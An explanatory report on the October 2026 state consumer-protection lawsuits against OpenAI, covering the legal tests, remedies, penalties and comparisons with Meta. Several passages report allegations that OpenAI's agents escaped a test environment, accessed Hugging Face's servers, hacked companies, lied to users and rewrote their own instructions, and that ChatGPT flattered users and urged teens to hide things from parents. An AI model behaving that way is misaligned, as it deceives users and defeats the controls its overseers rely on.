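# The eight-state lawsuits against OpenAI: the claims that go beyond child safety

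## The eight lawsuits and what they allege

On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued through its attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, under state consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive or unfair conduct in trade. Most news coverage dealt with harm to children, but the attorneys general also accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults about ChatGPT's safety, misleading the public about its safety testing, and giving rise to AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on computers with limited human direction) that hacked other companies. These claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

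### Who sued, and where

The eight suits are separate cases. Each attorney general filed a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit and states its allegations, in a trial court in their own state. Iowa calls its complaint a petition. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) lists all eight documents and notes that the states announced them together. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also share the same counsel and that large identical passages appear across the complaints.

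Because the states filed separately, eight judges will apply eight sets of statutes and may disagree. The complaints also share text, which is a reason not to count them as eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

Four of the attorneys general, Brenna Bird of Iowa, Kris Kobach of Kansas, Mike Hilgers of Nebraska and JB McCuskey of West Virginia, held a joint news conference at the Iowa State Capitol on the day of filing (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and Arizona's Kris Mayes is a Democrat. Carolino (2026), in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*, therefore describes Arizona, Idaho and Montana as a bipartisan coalition.

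"OpenAI" is itself shorthand for a group of companies. Arkansas names eight OpenAI firms in its 73-page complaint, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. The roles of the main ones appear in an earlier case, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which has five OpenAI entities as defendants. By Florida's account:

- OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent, which sets the safety mission and publishes the rules for how the models should behave.
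- OpenAI Group PBC is the overarching for-profit company, which builds and markets the products.
- OpenAI OpCo develops ChatGPT commercially and manages its subscriptions.
- OpenAI Holdings owns the core intellectual property.
- OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent.

Suing every company in the chain reduces a state's risk from later arguments over which one made a given statement or has the money to pay.

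In the eight suits, the attorneys general seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

### The claims about children

The attorneys general allege that OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers while knowing that it had encouraged suicide and self-harm. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states consider even the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app part of the deception. The states also object to ChatGPT's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter and agree with the user, and to its imitation of human emotion, both of which they describe as ways to build dependence. They say OpenAI collects and uses children's information without proper consent or age checks. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information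 and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, authorities or friends. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's or guardian's permission, and that its version for teenagers limits exposure to self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. OpenAI introduced that version only in August 2026, and the states' examples may all predate it. The states answer that the current version is not clearly any less dangerous.

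### The wider claims

The rest of the case concerns what OpenAI told adults about ChatGPT, what it told the public about safety testing, and what its agents did.

The claims that cover adults accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable" when it was not, an argument that Bernard and Hendrix describe as running parallel to the one about children. The states cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia and delusions, help with violence, poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking, all of which can affect users of any age. Levy attributes the claims about medical advice, paranoia and violence to Iowa's petition. Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, said that OpenAI represented ChatGPT to Arkansans as safe while knowing that it had significant risks and limitations. His statement contains both parts of a deception claim, a representation (a statement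 or other conduct that tells consumers something about a product) and a known fact that contradicts it. The Arizona Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, also refers in its title to Arizonans in general rather than only to parents or teenagers. In Nebraska, Hilgers spoke of deceived customers.

The testing claim is about OpenAI's conduct as a developer. The states say OpenAI misled people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Bernard and Hendrix list some of what the states regard as a façade, including OpenAI's largely abandoned nonprofit status and its unfulfilled pledge to put a larger share of its computing power into safety research. The states contrast this with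 warnings from whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs, and they accuse the company of rushing from one model release to the next. Chat transcripts are good evidence of harmful advice but will do little to prove the testing claim, so the states will need records of which tests OpenAI ran and when.

The last group concerns rogue agents, the press's term for AI agents that act outside what their operator authorised. One complaint uses the phrase "cyberhacking agents". According to Fortune, the states allege that OpenAI's models hacked into other companies, lied to human users and wrote themselves new mission instructions. The states draw on OpenAI's own disclosures, especially about a July 2026 incident in which agents running a security test gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate legal claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous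 agents. Stan reports that Arkansas is asking for unusually far-reaching orders, which would halt testing of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and ban models that can improve themselves until OpenAI can show that they will act in line with human values.

Idaho uses the most dramatic language, listing "disturbing cyberattacks, and now a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms to the public. The July incident is direct evidence for the cyberattacks, but the collapse is a forecast, and Idaho would need a different kind of proof for it. OpenAI says it is reviewing its "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident.

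The complaints overlap so heavily that press accounts often describe them together. The table below relies on those accounts and on the states' announcements. A name in a cell identifies an account that ties the claim to that state specifically. "As a group" means that Bernard and Hendrix or the Associated Press attribute the claim to the suits collectively, so it is unclear how much weight that state gives it.

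| State and court | Statements to adults | Safety testing | Rogue agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Maricopa County Superior Court | Arizona Attorney General | As a group | As a group |
| Arkansas, Faulkner County Circuit Court | Stan | As a group | Stan |
| Idaho, Ada County District Court | As a group | As a group | Fortune |
| Iowa, Polk County District Court | Levy | As a group | Bernard and Hendrix |
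| Kansas, Shawnee County District Court | As a group | As a group | Carolino |
| Montana, Lewis and Clark County District Court | As a group | As a group | As a group |
| Nebraska, Buffalo County District Court | Carolino | As a group | Carolino |
| West Virginia, Mason County Circuit Court | As a group | As a group | Carolino |

The entries for Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia under rogue agents are based on what their attorneys general and Iowa's said jointly about models going rogue. The accounts do not link the safety testing claim to any particular state. Iowa's count on agent testing and Arkansas's request for a halt are the closest matches, but both concern how OpenAI runs its tests, not what it told the public. Iowa filed its lawsuit in Polk County, although the Associated Press report that quotes Bird omits the state from its list of filers.

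### From Kentucky to Florida

Months earlier, Kansas Attorney General Kobach had warned AI companies in a letter that they might be held accountable in Kansas if they had "misrepresented or exaggerated the safety" of their products or had provided harmful material to minors. He demanded replies by 30 January 2026. Kobach thus treated exaggerated safety claims as wrong whether or not a child was involved.

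Kentucky provided the first legal model for the October suits when it sued Character Technologies in January 2026. The company runs Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented personas. That case centred on children, and OpenAI was not a defendant. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* called the complaint a template that other states could adapt under their own consumer protection statutes, privacy laws and codes for online products that children use. Several of the eight states did roughly that. Nebraska sued under two general consumer statutes and its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, and Arkansas sued under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a privacy law for children and teenagers.

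By about May 2026, Iowa was preparing for a wider case. In a request to hire outside lawyers, the Iowa Attorney General described an investigation into OpenAI's possible negligent, unfair or deceptive provision of products, "including but not limited to ChatGPT". The attorney general recommended a contingent fee, under which the firm's pay depends on what the state recovers, and acknowledged that the claims were novel and complex and that none had yet reached judgment in court. Meanwhile, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, led ten states, including West Virginia, in asking the federal securities regulator to scrutinize OpenAI's filings especially strictly. According to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, the aim was to protect state pension funds and individual investors.

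Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, described the suit against OpenAI and its leader as the first led by a state, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World also lists Pennsylvania among the states that had already sued OpenAI, but the name of the linked file indicates that it is a complaint about Character.AI.

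Florida filed in Highlands County under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It also claims public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. According to the privacy organisation EPIC, Florida's requests include a finding that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers, limits on the use of minors' data, and an end to representing ChatGPT as safe. Florida expressly disclaims any federal claim. Such a claim could let OpenAI move the case out of state court.

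Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a defendant in his own right. The Florida Attorney General alleges that he personally directed the design, safety policies and deployment of ChatGPT, and chose which features went into production. On that theory, his liability comes from his own acts rather than from his title alone. Florida calls his conduct reckless and wilful and says he personally benefited from it.

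### What was already broader in Florida's case

Florida's complaint includes a full argument about adults. Under one heading, Florida accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as "Trustworthy, Reliable, and Safe", and most of the evidence it cites there is advertising aimed at adults. One campaign, "Generations of Farming", promoted ChatGPT as a tool for running a 2,000-acre family farm by recording harvests, mapping seed plantings and diagnosing crop problems. Another followed a family tamale business that used it for pricing, coding and human resources. Florida also cites social media posts that encouraged people to trust ChatGPT with managing their healthcare, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

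Florida objects partly because, it says, the advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information. Lawyers call this an omission, a failure to disclose a fact consumers needed to avoid being misled. As proof that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbot answers about the news misrepresented it, and a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that found wild conspiracy claims. The 45% figure covers several companies' chatbots and concerns only news, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT misdiagnoses a crop or a patient.

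The alleged injuries also extend beyond children. Florida alleges that ChatGPT aided mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide, eroded users' critical thinking and led to professionals being publicly humiliated. In its written reply, as quoted by News From The States, OpenAI cited a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, a tool that predicts a user's age, and parental controls. These measures don't address the allegation that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT to a farmer.

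Florida's suit included part of one of the two other groups of claims. The state attorney general's office said that OpenAI and Altman put speed to market ahead of safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, which is close to the later accusation about testing. Florida filed a month before the Hugging Face incident, so its complaint could not include the claims about hacking by OpenAI's agents that appear in the October suits. It does mention agents, but as a product that OpenAI promoted for booking trips, planning dinner parties and updating spreadsheets.

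### From the June inquiry to October

Eleven days after Florida chose to sue on its own, news broke that a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating OpenAI. The coalition had asked the company for information on a wide range of topics, and OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from the lawyer's newsletter theinnovationattorney, identifies the request as a subpoena, a compulsory demand for evidence, served on 12 June. It explains that one attorney general usually leads such an investigation, the states pool what they learn, and a single subpoena gathers evidence for all of them.

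The July hack gave the attorneys general a new subject, and on 3 August Bird announced that Iowa was leading 15 states in demanding answers about it, in the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In the coalition's letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) made an argument that does not involve children, that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated. Later in August Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to a settlement that the Associated Press put at $18 billion, ending claims by nearly every state over harm to teenagers. The settlement showed what coordinated state litigation against a technology company could yield. On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would halt the development of ChatGPT while the state's case runs.

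The eight suits followed about two weeks later, and other states sued before those cases were resolved. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, also over claims that ChatGPT is safe (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). California sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens with the attack on Hugging Face and alleges that OpenAI assured the public it strictly controlled its experimental tests when it had missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

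## What state consumer protection laws forbid and what courts can order

To win, the attorneys general must show that OpenAI broke a consumer protection statute. Most of these statutes are modeled on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, explained what it means by "unfair" in 1980 and "deceptive" in 1983. Legislatures in Arizona, Montana and West Virginia refer their courts to federal interpretations of these terms, and judges in other states often consult them too. State courts can still depart from the FTC's approach, and several of the eight statutes add requirements about what the company knew.

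Deception and unfairness are separate wrongs. A statement doesn't have to injure anyone to be deceptive, and a practice can be unfair even if everything the company said about it was true.

### Deceptive practices

Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The company made a representation, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead consumers.
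- Consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances would be among those misled.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product.

A representation can be express or implied. "ChatGPT is safe for teenagers" would be an express one. An advertisement in which a farmer relies on ChatGPT to diagnose a crop problem may imply that the diagnosis is good enough to act on. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so an accurate disclaimer in small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. OpenAI can therefore rely on a warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes only if consumers would notice it and understand how it limits the main claim.

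The FTC distinguishes two kinds of omission, half-truths and silence. A company that praises a product's safety while leaving out a known danger tells a half-truth, which can be deceptive. If the company says nothing about safety, the FTC usually treats the silence as a possible unfair practice. The Arizona, Arkansas, Iowa and West Virginia statutes address concealment of a material fact more directly, but only if the company intended others to rely on the concealment.

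Iowa's case depends partly on omissions. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors. Iowa brought a similar claim in February 2026, when it sued a carmaker and its data subsidiary under the same consumer fraud act. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Iowa attorney general files lawsuit against automaker* (2026), the state alleged that the companies collected and sold Iowans' driving data without their knowledge or consent. That claim concerned a specific undisclosed business practice, whereas a claim that OpenAI didn't disclose that ChatGPT can be dangerous is much broader. Iowa will need to identify the particular dangers OpenAI knew about and should have disclosed.

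A state does not have to produce a customer who believed the statement. It is enough that the statement was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the FTC holds the seller responsible for the false one. If a company aims a statement at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, which helps the states with their claims about teenagers. The wider claims concern the general public, and OpenAI can argue that an ordinary adult in 2026 already knows that chatbots make mistakes. The states can reply that an adult who knows this may still not know that a chatbot might reinforce a delusion or help to plan an attack.

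Materiality should be easier to prove for many of the statements. The FTC presumes that claims are material if they are express or significantly involve health or safety. OpenAI could try to rebut the presumption, but it would be awkward to argue that customers do not care whether its product is safe. Statements about internal testing are less straightforward because, although they concern safety, a state would have to connect them to a consumer decision, such as whether to subscribe, trust an answer or let a child use the app.

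The conduct must also be part of trade. A line in an advertisement plainly qualifies, while testimony to legislators or a technical paper for researchers has a weaker link to a sale. Many people use ChatGPT without paying, which raises the question of whether they are consumers. In 2024 the Indiana Court of Appeals revived the state's suit against TikTok, holding that giving a company personal data in return for access to its app could count as a consumer transaction. The decision does not bind courts in the eight states, but it may be useful in Kansas, where the statute covers deception "in connection with a consumer transaction".

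### Unfair practices

An unfair practice is unlawful because of the harm it does. The FTC set out the modern test in 1980, and Congress wrote it into the federal act in 1994. It has three parts:

- **The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.** This usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss to many people can be enough. The FTC does not ordinarily count emotional upset on its own.
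- **Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.** People cannot protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, or one they have no practical way to escape.
- **Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.** The comparison includes the cost of making the product safer.

The FTC's 1984 decision about International Harvester, a tractor manufacturer, shows how unfairness differs from deception. The company knew that hot fuel could spurt from some of its tractors when a driver loosened the fuel cap, and it did not adequately warn owners. Several people suffered serious burns and one died. The FTC found that the company's silence was not deceptive, because most owners had no particular belief about this danger and so were not misled. But it found the failure to warn unfair, because the injuries were severe, farmers could not avoid a hazard they had not heard of, and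 a proper warning would have cost little by comparison.

States could argue an unfairness claim against OpenAI in the same way. Physical harm after dangerous medical advice fits the first part of the test well. Damage to critical thinking and emotional dependence fit less well unless a state can show a concrete loss. Whether users could reasonably have avoided the harm will vary. Someone who asks about tax can check the answer with an accountant, but a person in the middle of a delusion may be unable to judge what the chatbot tells them.

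At the joint news conference, Opsahl reports, Iowa's Brenna Bird quoted Sam Altman's view that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what the technology offers, and replied that the attorneys general "refuse to accept that". The federal test weighs harms against benefits, so neither position settles the question. A useful product may lawfully cause some harm, but its overall usefulness does not excuse an injury that the company could have prevented cheaply. The states' best argument would compare ChatGPT with a feasible safer version rather than with no ChatGPT.

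State laws differ more on unfairness than on deception. Iowa's statute defines an unfair practice almost as the federal act does. The Montana Supreme Court has used an older and looser test, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is unethical, oppressive or substantially injurious. Kansas and Arkansas instead prohibit "unconscionable" practices, a word that courts usually associate with taking serious advantage of someone. The same evidence about ChatGPT could therefore meet Montana's test but not Kansas's.

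### Puffery

OpenAI may argue that some of its statements were puffery, praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on. The FTC's 1983 statement excludes obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. Under the same statement, an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it or if consumers would reasonably take it to imply a fact.

Courts often ask whether anyone could test an advertising claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Papa John's pizza slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", was puffery on its own. The slogan became misleading when the company used it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but the rival that sued lost because it had not proved that the comparisons were material to customers' buying decisions. Courts have sometimes treated safety claims differently. In 2015 a federal judge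 in California declined to dismiss a legal claim over Uber's boast that it offered the "safest ride on the road", because readers could take it to mean that its rides were measurably safer than taxis.

In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a company that sold AI software to hospitals and advertised a very low rate of severe "hallucinations", or invented statements. Texas alleged that the figures were likely inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to explain what its accuracy measures meant and how it calculated them. A published error rate is a factual claim that an expert can check, while "trustworthy and reliable", the phrase at issue in the suits against OpenAI, is much closer to ordinary praise. The states can strengthen their argument about the phrase by pairing it with advertisements that show ChatGPT doing a particular job or with specific descriptions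 of safeguards.

Kansas has an unusual advantage because its statute expressly covers the wilful use of "exaggeration" about a material fact. Exaggeration alone is therefore not a defence in Kansas, though a court could still find a slogan too vague to concern any fact. Attorney General Kris Kobach used similar language in an earlier letter warning AI companies not to exaggerate the safety of their products.

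The state cases against Meta offer indirect guidance on how judges treat a technology company's safety statements. In June 2026 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to resolve the states' claims before trial. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), she found factual disputes over alleged deception, harmful design and Meta's knowledge of users under 13. Because judges can reject pure puffery without a trial, her decision suggests that at least some of Meta's statements were specific enough for a jury to consider. But JURIST describes no separate ruling on puffery, and a settlement in August ended the trial before a verdict.

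In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in unconscionable practices. The state's evidence focused on risks to children, so the verdict better supports the claim that OpenAI misled parents than the claim that it oversold ChatGPT to adults. Neither case settles whether describing an AI chatbot to the general public as "safe" is a factual claim.

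### The statutes behind the eight suits

The table below lists each state's main consumer statute and what an attorney general must prove under it. It also includes Nebraska's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, which *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026), from the local radio station KVSH, lists among the laws the state pleads. The table omits state privacy laws, though Bernard and Hendrix report that Montana also brings claims under such laws.

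Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) gives the penalties that Iowa and Idaho seek, and that Nebraska seeks under its design code. Stan gives the figures for Arkansas, and *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, from the law firm Kelley Drye, describes the Kansas maximum. The figures for Arizona, Montana, West Virginia and Nebraska's two general acts are the limits in those states' codes as of 2025.

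| Statute | Knowledge or intent | Must anyone have relied on the statement or suffered harm? | Maximum civil penalty per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona Consumer Fraud Act | None for a false statement; intent that others rely for an omission; wilfulness for penalties, which includes cases where the company should have known | No | $10,000 |
| Arkansas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Knowledge for false claims about a product's characteristics; intent that others rely for an omission | No, in a suit by the attorney general | $10,000, plus $10,000 where the victim is older or disabled |
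| Idaho Consumer Protection Act | The company knew, or with due care should have known | No | $5,000 |
| Iowa Consumer Fraud Act | None for a false statement when the state seeks an injunction or repayment; intent that others rely for an omission | No | $40,000 |
| Kansas Consumer Protection Act | Knowledge or reason to know for false claims about characteristics; wilfulness for exaggerations and omissions | No | $10,000, with a possible further $10,000 |
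| Montana Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Act | None for the violation; wilfulness for penalties | No | $10,000 |
| Nebraska Consumer Protection Act and Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act | None | No | $2,000 under each act |
| Nebraska Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act | No deception required; the duties concern the design of services that minors use | No deceived consumer required | $50,000 |
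| West Virginia Consumer Credit and Protection Act | Intent that others rely for an omission; repeated and wilful violations for penalties | No | $5,000 |

The attorneys general do not have to prove that a particular resident relied on OpenAI's statements and was harmed as a result. This gives them a large advantage over the private plaintiffs suing the company, who usually have to connect its conduct to their own injury. In Arkansas, for example, a private plaintiff suing under the same act must show a financial loss that resulted from relying on the unlawful practice.

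OpenAI's knowledge still affects whether Arizona, Montana and West Virginia can collect penalties at all, and which claims Kansas can bring. Internal warnings and test results could show both that a safety statement was false and that the company knew or should have known it.

Much more money may depend on Nebraska's claims about children than on its other claims. The maximum penalty for one violation of the design code is 25 times the maximum under either general act. Nebraska can argue that OpenAI deceived every adult who saw an advertisement, but it would need 25 such violations to match the maximum penalty for one design code violation involving a minor.

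### The orders the states want

Civil penalties go to the state and punish past conduct. Restitution repays consumers, and an injunction controls what the company does next. The suits ask for different combinations of these. Arkansas wants penalties, repayment to users and damages. Radar Digital reports that Iowa also wants repayment, and wants OpenAI to delete all data about Iowa residents that it obtained before the ruling. That demand would cover adults as well as children. Iowa also wants OpenAI to verify users' ages, explain how it uses data and obtain informed consent before it collects sensitive personal information.

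An order about general safety claims would mostly regulate what OpenAI tells people. Iowa's Attorney General has asked for this kind of order in the state's suit against TikTok, seeking a permanent injunction against misleading statements and unfair conduct. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes a similar request in Florida's suit. An order simply to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe would leave much unclear, so a judge would have to specify which statements OpenAI must stop making, or what evidence it needs before making them.

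In 2025, a final FTC order required DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence. The order dealt with a claim made to adults about an AI product's competence, and it let the company keep selling the product. A comparable order against OpenAI might stop it from calling ChatGPT reliable for medical questions until it had tested the claim. OpenAI could comply by changing its advertisements without changing the model.

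An order about minors would require OpenAI to change its product by identifying which users are minors and applying different rules to them. Nebraska's requests concern age identification, parental controls and limits on potentially harmful features. Meta's settlement is far more detailed. According to JURIST, it includes a two-hour combined daily limit for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, a block from midnight to 6 a.m., stronger age checks and a feed that does not depend on a user's personal data. Most of these duties last for 10 years, under the supervision of an independent auditor. They protect young users regardless of what Meta says about safety, but they do almost nothing for an adult who receives dangerous advice.

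Several states also want court orders governing how OpenAI tests and deploys its models. Arkansas has asked for a halt to testing, and Radar Digital reports that Iowa wants to suspend new tests of advanced models until third parties verify the safeguards. Idaho wants to bar OpenAI from deploying such models or continuing to test them outside secure environments. It also wants independent verification and reports of incidents in which autonomous systems exceed their controls.

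These requests would be hard to justify on deception alone. Courts generally fit an injunction to the violation, and the obvious remedy for a misleading statement about testing is to stop or correct the statement. A state would have a stronger case for controlling the tests themselves if it proved that the testing was an unfair practice. The orders with the widest consequences therefore depend on the unfairness claim, one of the less familiar parts of the case.

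Many consumer cases end before a judge has to decide such questions. Kelley Drye reports that the Kansas office resolves its cases mainly through consent judgments, which are agreements that a court enters as its own orders. A company can agree to duties that the state might have struggled to win at trial.

### How the penalties could add up

The total penalty depends on both the maximum per violation and what a court counts as one violation. The court could count each misleading statement or each consumer the statements reached. Kansas may also count each day the conduct continues, according to Kelley Drye.

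Suppose that a court finds that OpenAI made 20 misleading statements, and that those statements reached 100,000 users in the state. These numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the suits. At $10,000 per violation, the Arkansas maximum would be:

- per statement: 20 × $10,000 = $200,000
- per user: 100,000 × $10,000 = $1 billion.

The second result is 5,000 times the first, although OpenAI's conduct is identical. The same facts would give these maximums in other states:

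| General consumer statute | Counted per statement | Counted per user |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, $10,000 | $200,000 | $1 billion |
| Idaho, $5,000 | $100,000 | $500 million |
| Nebraska, $2,000 under one act | $40,000 | $200 million |
| Iowa, $40,000 | $800,000 | Restricted by statute |

Iowa has the highest maximum penalty per violation among the general statutes, but under its law, conduct does not count as several violations just because the company repeated it to more than one person. One national advertising campaign might therefore produce a smaller maximum total penalty in Iowa than in Idaho, where the maximum per violation is an eighth as large.

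A single Arkansas case used both kinds of counting. In 2012 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson and a subsidiary to pay about $1.2 billion over the marketing of Risperdal, an antipsychotic. Under a Medicaid fraud law, the judge counted about 239,000 prescriptions at $5,000 each. Under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, he counted about 4,600 letters to doctors at $2,500 each, for a total of roughly $11 million. The Arkansas Supreme Court overturned both awards in 2014 for reasons unrelated to the counting.

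The Johnson & Johnson judge also set the penalty for each letter below the maximum, and a judge could do the same for OpenAI. The constitutional ban on excessive fines further limits penalties. Multiplying the largest available penalty by the number of ChatGPT users in a state would therefore poorly predict what OpenAI might pay, even if the figure helps the state in negotiations.

### What Meta paid

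Meta is the obvious comparison, but reports of what it paid vary widely because they describe different awards and agreements. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which is based on reporting by the technology newsletter Platformer, says the states' consumer protection strategy won $942 million from Meta. That total matches the sum of two awards in New Mexico, a $375 million civil penalty from a jury in March 2026 and a $567 million fund that a court ordered in August to reduce harm to young people. At New Mexico's maximum of $5,000 per violation, the jury's award corresponds to 75,000 violations. The fund pays to repair a public harm, which is the usual remedy for public nuisance, so only about 40% of the $942 million is the kind of penalty the eight states could seek for deception.

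The much larger figures come from Meta's August settlement. JURIST reports that the main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and is worth up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, which brings the total to roughly $18 billion. Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice* uses the combined figure and includes Texas in its count of 48 states.

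Chat GPT Is Eating the World puts the main agreement, without Texas, at $16.7 billion. Techopedia gives the more exact figure of $16.68 billion and notes that California rounds it to $17 billion. Neither explains the remaining difference of about $0.4 billion from JURIST's figure. For a comparison with OpenAI, "up to $17.1 billion, plus Texas" is clearer than either headline number.

Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that $12 billion is guaranteed, while roughly another $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. Meta will pay the guaranteed part over 10 years, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Divided equally among the 51 governments in the main agreement, $12 billion would be about $235 million each, or less than $24 million a year. Actual shares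 may differ, but this average is a better guide to what one state might gain than the national total is.

An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) understood the settlement to be the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco cases. It was still far below the potential penalties the states had argued for, which Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The main agreement's maximum would be less than 9% of even $200 billion. Investors apparently did not consider the amount ruinous, since Meta's shares rose 2.3% after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Techopedia.

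Eight states have sued OpenAI so far, compared with the 42 attorneys general involved in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. If OpenAI settles with the eight states, it could still face claims from others, including private plaintiffs. Meta's agreement left lawsuits by individuals and school districts in place. Chat GPT Is Eating the World unofficially counted around 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in mid-October.

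The comparison with the Meta settlement is weakest for the claims about adults. The states accused Meta of misleading the public, but the settlement's main restrictions concern teenagers, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix quote Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, as saying that the settlement puts AI developers on notice about their strategy for children and teenagers. The settlement does not show how much a company might have to pay for telling adults that a product is more reliable than it is.

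## What the states say OpenAI told adults about ChatGPT

A deception claim needs a statement or omission that would mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters, so the adult case begins with what OpenAI told the public. Arizona gives a long list, and the other states essentially repeat its allegations, according to Kampmark (2026), in *Defective Products*, a commentary hostile to OpenAI. Arizona alleges that OpenAI has misdescribed its chatbot's abilities, proper uses and risks since November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched. By Arizona's account, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT:

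- offers reliable medical advice
- does complex work like a team of PhD-level experts, with no need for human oversight
- can manage personal finances and file tax returns
- encourages critical thinking
- places limits on risky or unsafe requests.

The states also object to broader assurances. Kampmark mentions OpenAI's "safe by default" messaging, and West Virginia says the company led the public to believe that ChatGPT "puts safety first" (Schulz, 2026, *AG McCuskey Sues Makers Of ChatGPT For Violating Consumer Protection Laws*). OpenAI could defend these phrases as puffery more easily than it could defend a claim about medical advice or tax returns, which an expert can check.

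Kampmark does not date the individual statements. The table pairs four disputed subjects with dated public statements by OpenAI, which may not be the passages the states quote.

| Subject | OpenAI's public statement | Date and place |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | GPT-5 is its "best model yet for health-related questions" | 7 August 2025, GPT-5 announcement |
| Expertise | GPT-5 is like having a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket | 7 August 2025, Sam Altman at the GPT-5 launch |
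| Flattery and false beliefs | The assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or always agree | 12 February 2025, Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models |
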